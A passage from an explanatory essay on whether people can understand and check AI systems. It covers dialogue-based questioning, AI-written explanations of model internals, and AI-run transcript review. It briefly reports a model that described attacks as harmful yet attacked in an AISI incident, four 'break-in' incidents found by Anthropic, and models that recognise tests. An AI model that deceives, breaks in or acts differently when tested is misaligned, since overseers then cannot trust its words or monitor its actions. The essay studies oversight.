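- People may gradually stop caring how AI works.

The fourth danger has already occurred with Sonnet 4.5, and the decline in readable chains of thought fits the general warning. But some developments make AI easier to understand. Cammarata's image network became readable because of changes that engineers had introduced to make networks learn better. The AI systems that make AI development harder to follow can also help people follow it. In the Goodfire study, for example, AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions, a job too large for people.

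Horvitz and West recommend studying how AI agents interact, encouraging them to communicate in ways people can follow, and supplementing the usual benchmarks with more realistic tests. They also say that systems that contribute to their own development should produce explanations people can examine. How much these explanations would help depends on whether people can tell a good one from a bad one.

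### Explanation through dialogue

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, think people can often get the explanations they need by questioning an AI system. In an article for Warwick Business School, they point out that people decide whether to trust a colleague by asking for reasons, not by inspecting the around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections in the colleague's brain.

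Chater and Myers acknowledge that the reasons people give for their behaviour are often wrong. Psychologists have found that people regularly make up plausible explanations afterwards, without meaning to deceive anyone. Chater and Myers think dialogue still works because we test what people tell us. We ask what they would say if an assumption changed, compare their answers over time and challenge contradictions. They recommend questioning AI systems in this way for as long as the systems are in use, not only before release.

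The AISI incident is a difficult case for this view. Claude Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would be harmful, so someone who had only questioned it might have expected it not to attack. Chater and Myers could rightly reply that good questioning includes comparing a system's words with its actions, but this helps only after somebody has seen the actions.

They also accept that dialogue between humans has an advantage, because people have similar brains, bodies and histories and can guess what another person probably wants or believes. Such guesses are much less safe with a language model. They warn that a capable system could pass all their checks and still be unreliable or deceptive, and they agree that internal mechanisms matter a great deal for safety. Dialogue therefore seems most useful where people can check the answer independently and undo any mistake. For instance, someone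 who gets help with a spreadsheet can ask about a formula and then test it on numbers they have worked out by hand.

### Explanations written by AI

People can also use one AI system to explain what happens inside another. The natural language autoencoders built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn a model's internal activity into sentences. In an automated test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to these sentences did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

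The sentences must therefore contain real information about the model. But AI agents did the investigating, so the result doesn't show that a human reader would understand the model or notice a false sentence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activity that produced it, and that the system may invent thoughts the model never had. The copy of the model that writes the sentences and the copy that decodes them might also come to use words in a sense that works for them but misleads people, much as "lack" turned out to mean "be brief" to Gemma.

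To find out whether people can check such explanations, experimenters would have to mix in some false ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations are true. A reader who believes all of them is right 80 times. A more careful reader who rejects ten of the 20 false ones and ten of the true ones is also right 80 times, but only the careful reader can tell true from false at all. Experimenters therefore need to count how many false explanations readers accept and, separately, how many true ones they reject. Asking readers whether an explanation was clear wouldn't be enough, because people tend to overrate how well they understand mechanisms.

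The readers should also have to use what they learned. The study of four chess grandmasters tested this with new puzzles, and their scores improved. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the grandmasters' comments also suggested some explicit understanding of AlphaZero's ideas, though it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was. But the grandmasters learned from examples of good play, and a written explanation can be persuasive in ways that a chess position can't.

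According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who applies AI to physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but he thinks other tools, possibly AI systems, could break the solutions into manageable pieces.

### Who checks the explainer

If an AI system explains another system, people need a reason to trust the explainer. They could ask a third system to check it, but then they would need a reason to trust the third, and so on.

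Anthropic had this problem when it searched for incidents like the four break-ins. The first AI-run search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, but missed a set from tests that also had internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs such as public web addresses picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

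A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review all 9.2 million, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI system. The system found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that the review worked, but a reviewer that missed a quarter of serious incidents would still have about a one in three chance of finding all four. Anthropic could measure how much the reviewer missed by hiding many more known examples among the transcripts.

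The regress stops when people can test a claim without relying on the system that made it, and testing an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,633. Someone who divides by each prime number in turn will fail 23 times before reaching 89. But if an AI system offers 89 and 97 as the answer, anyone can check it with one multiplication, whether or not the system is honest.

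People can check some of the claims that AI systems make about models. If an AI system identifies a transcript that contains a break-in, a person can read that transcript. If it claims that a certain pattern of activity makes a model recognise tests, researchers can suppress the pattern and see whether the model still recognises them. The researchers need enough background to know what result to expect and to notice other explanations for it. Without that background, they would be like a tenth-century reader with a blueprint for an air conditioner, unable to predict what the machine would do. They also need to be able to run the experiment safely.

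It is much harder to check a claim that something doesn't exist. Reading one transcript can't show that the other 481 million are harmless, and one experiment can't show that a model will never deceive anyone. Lean can check a proof about infinitely many cases, but only once someone has stated the theorem exactly, and nobody has yet defined an honest or safe model that exactly. An AI system's explanation of why a model is safe could therefore be correct in every part that people test and still omit something important.
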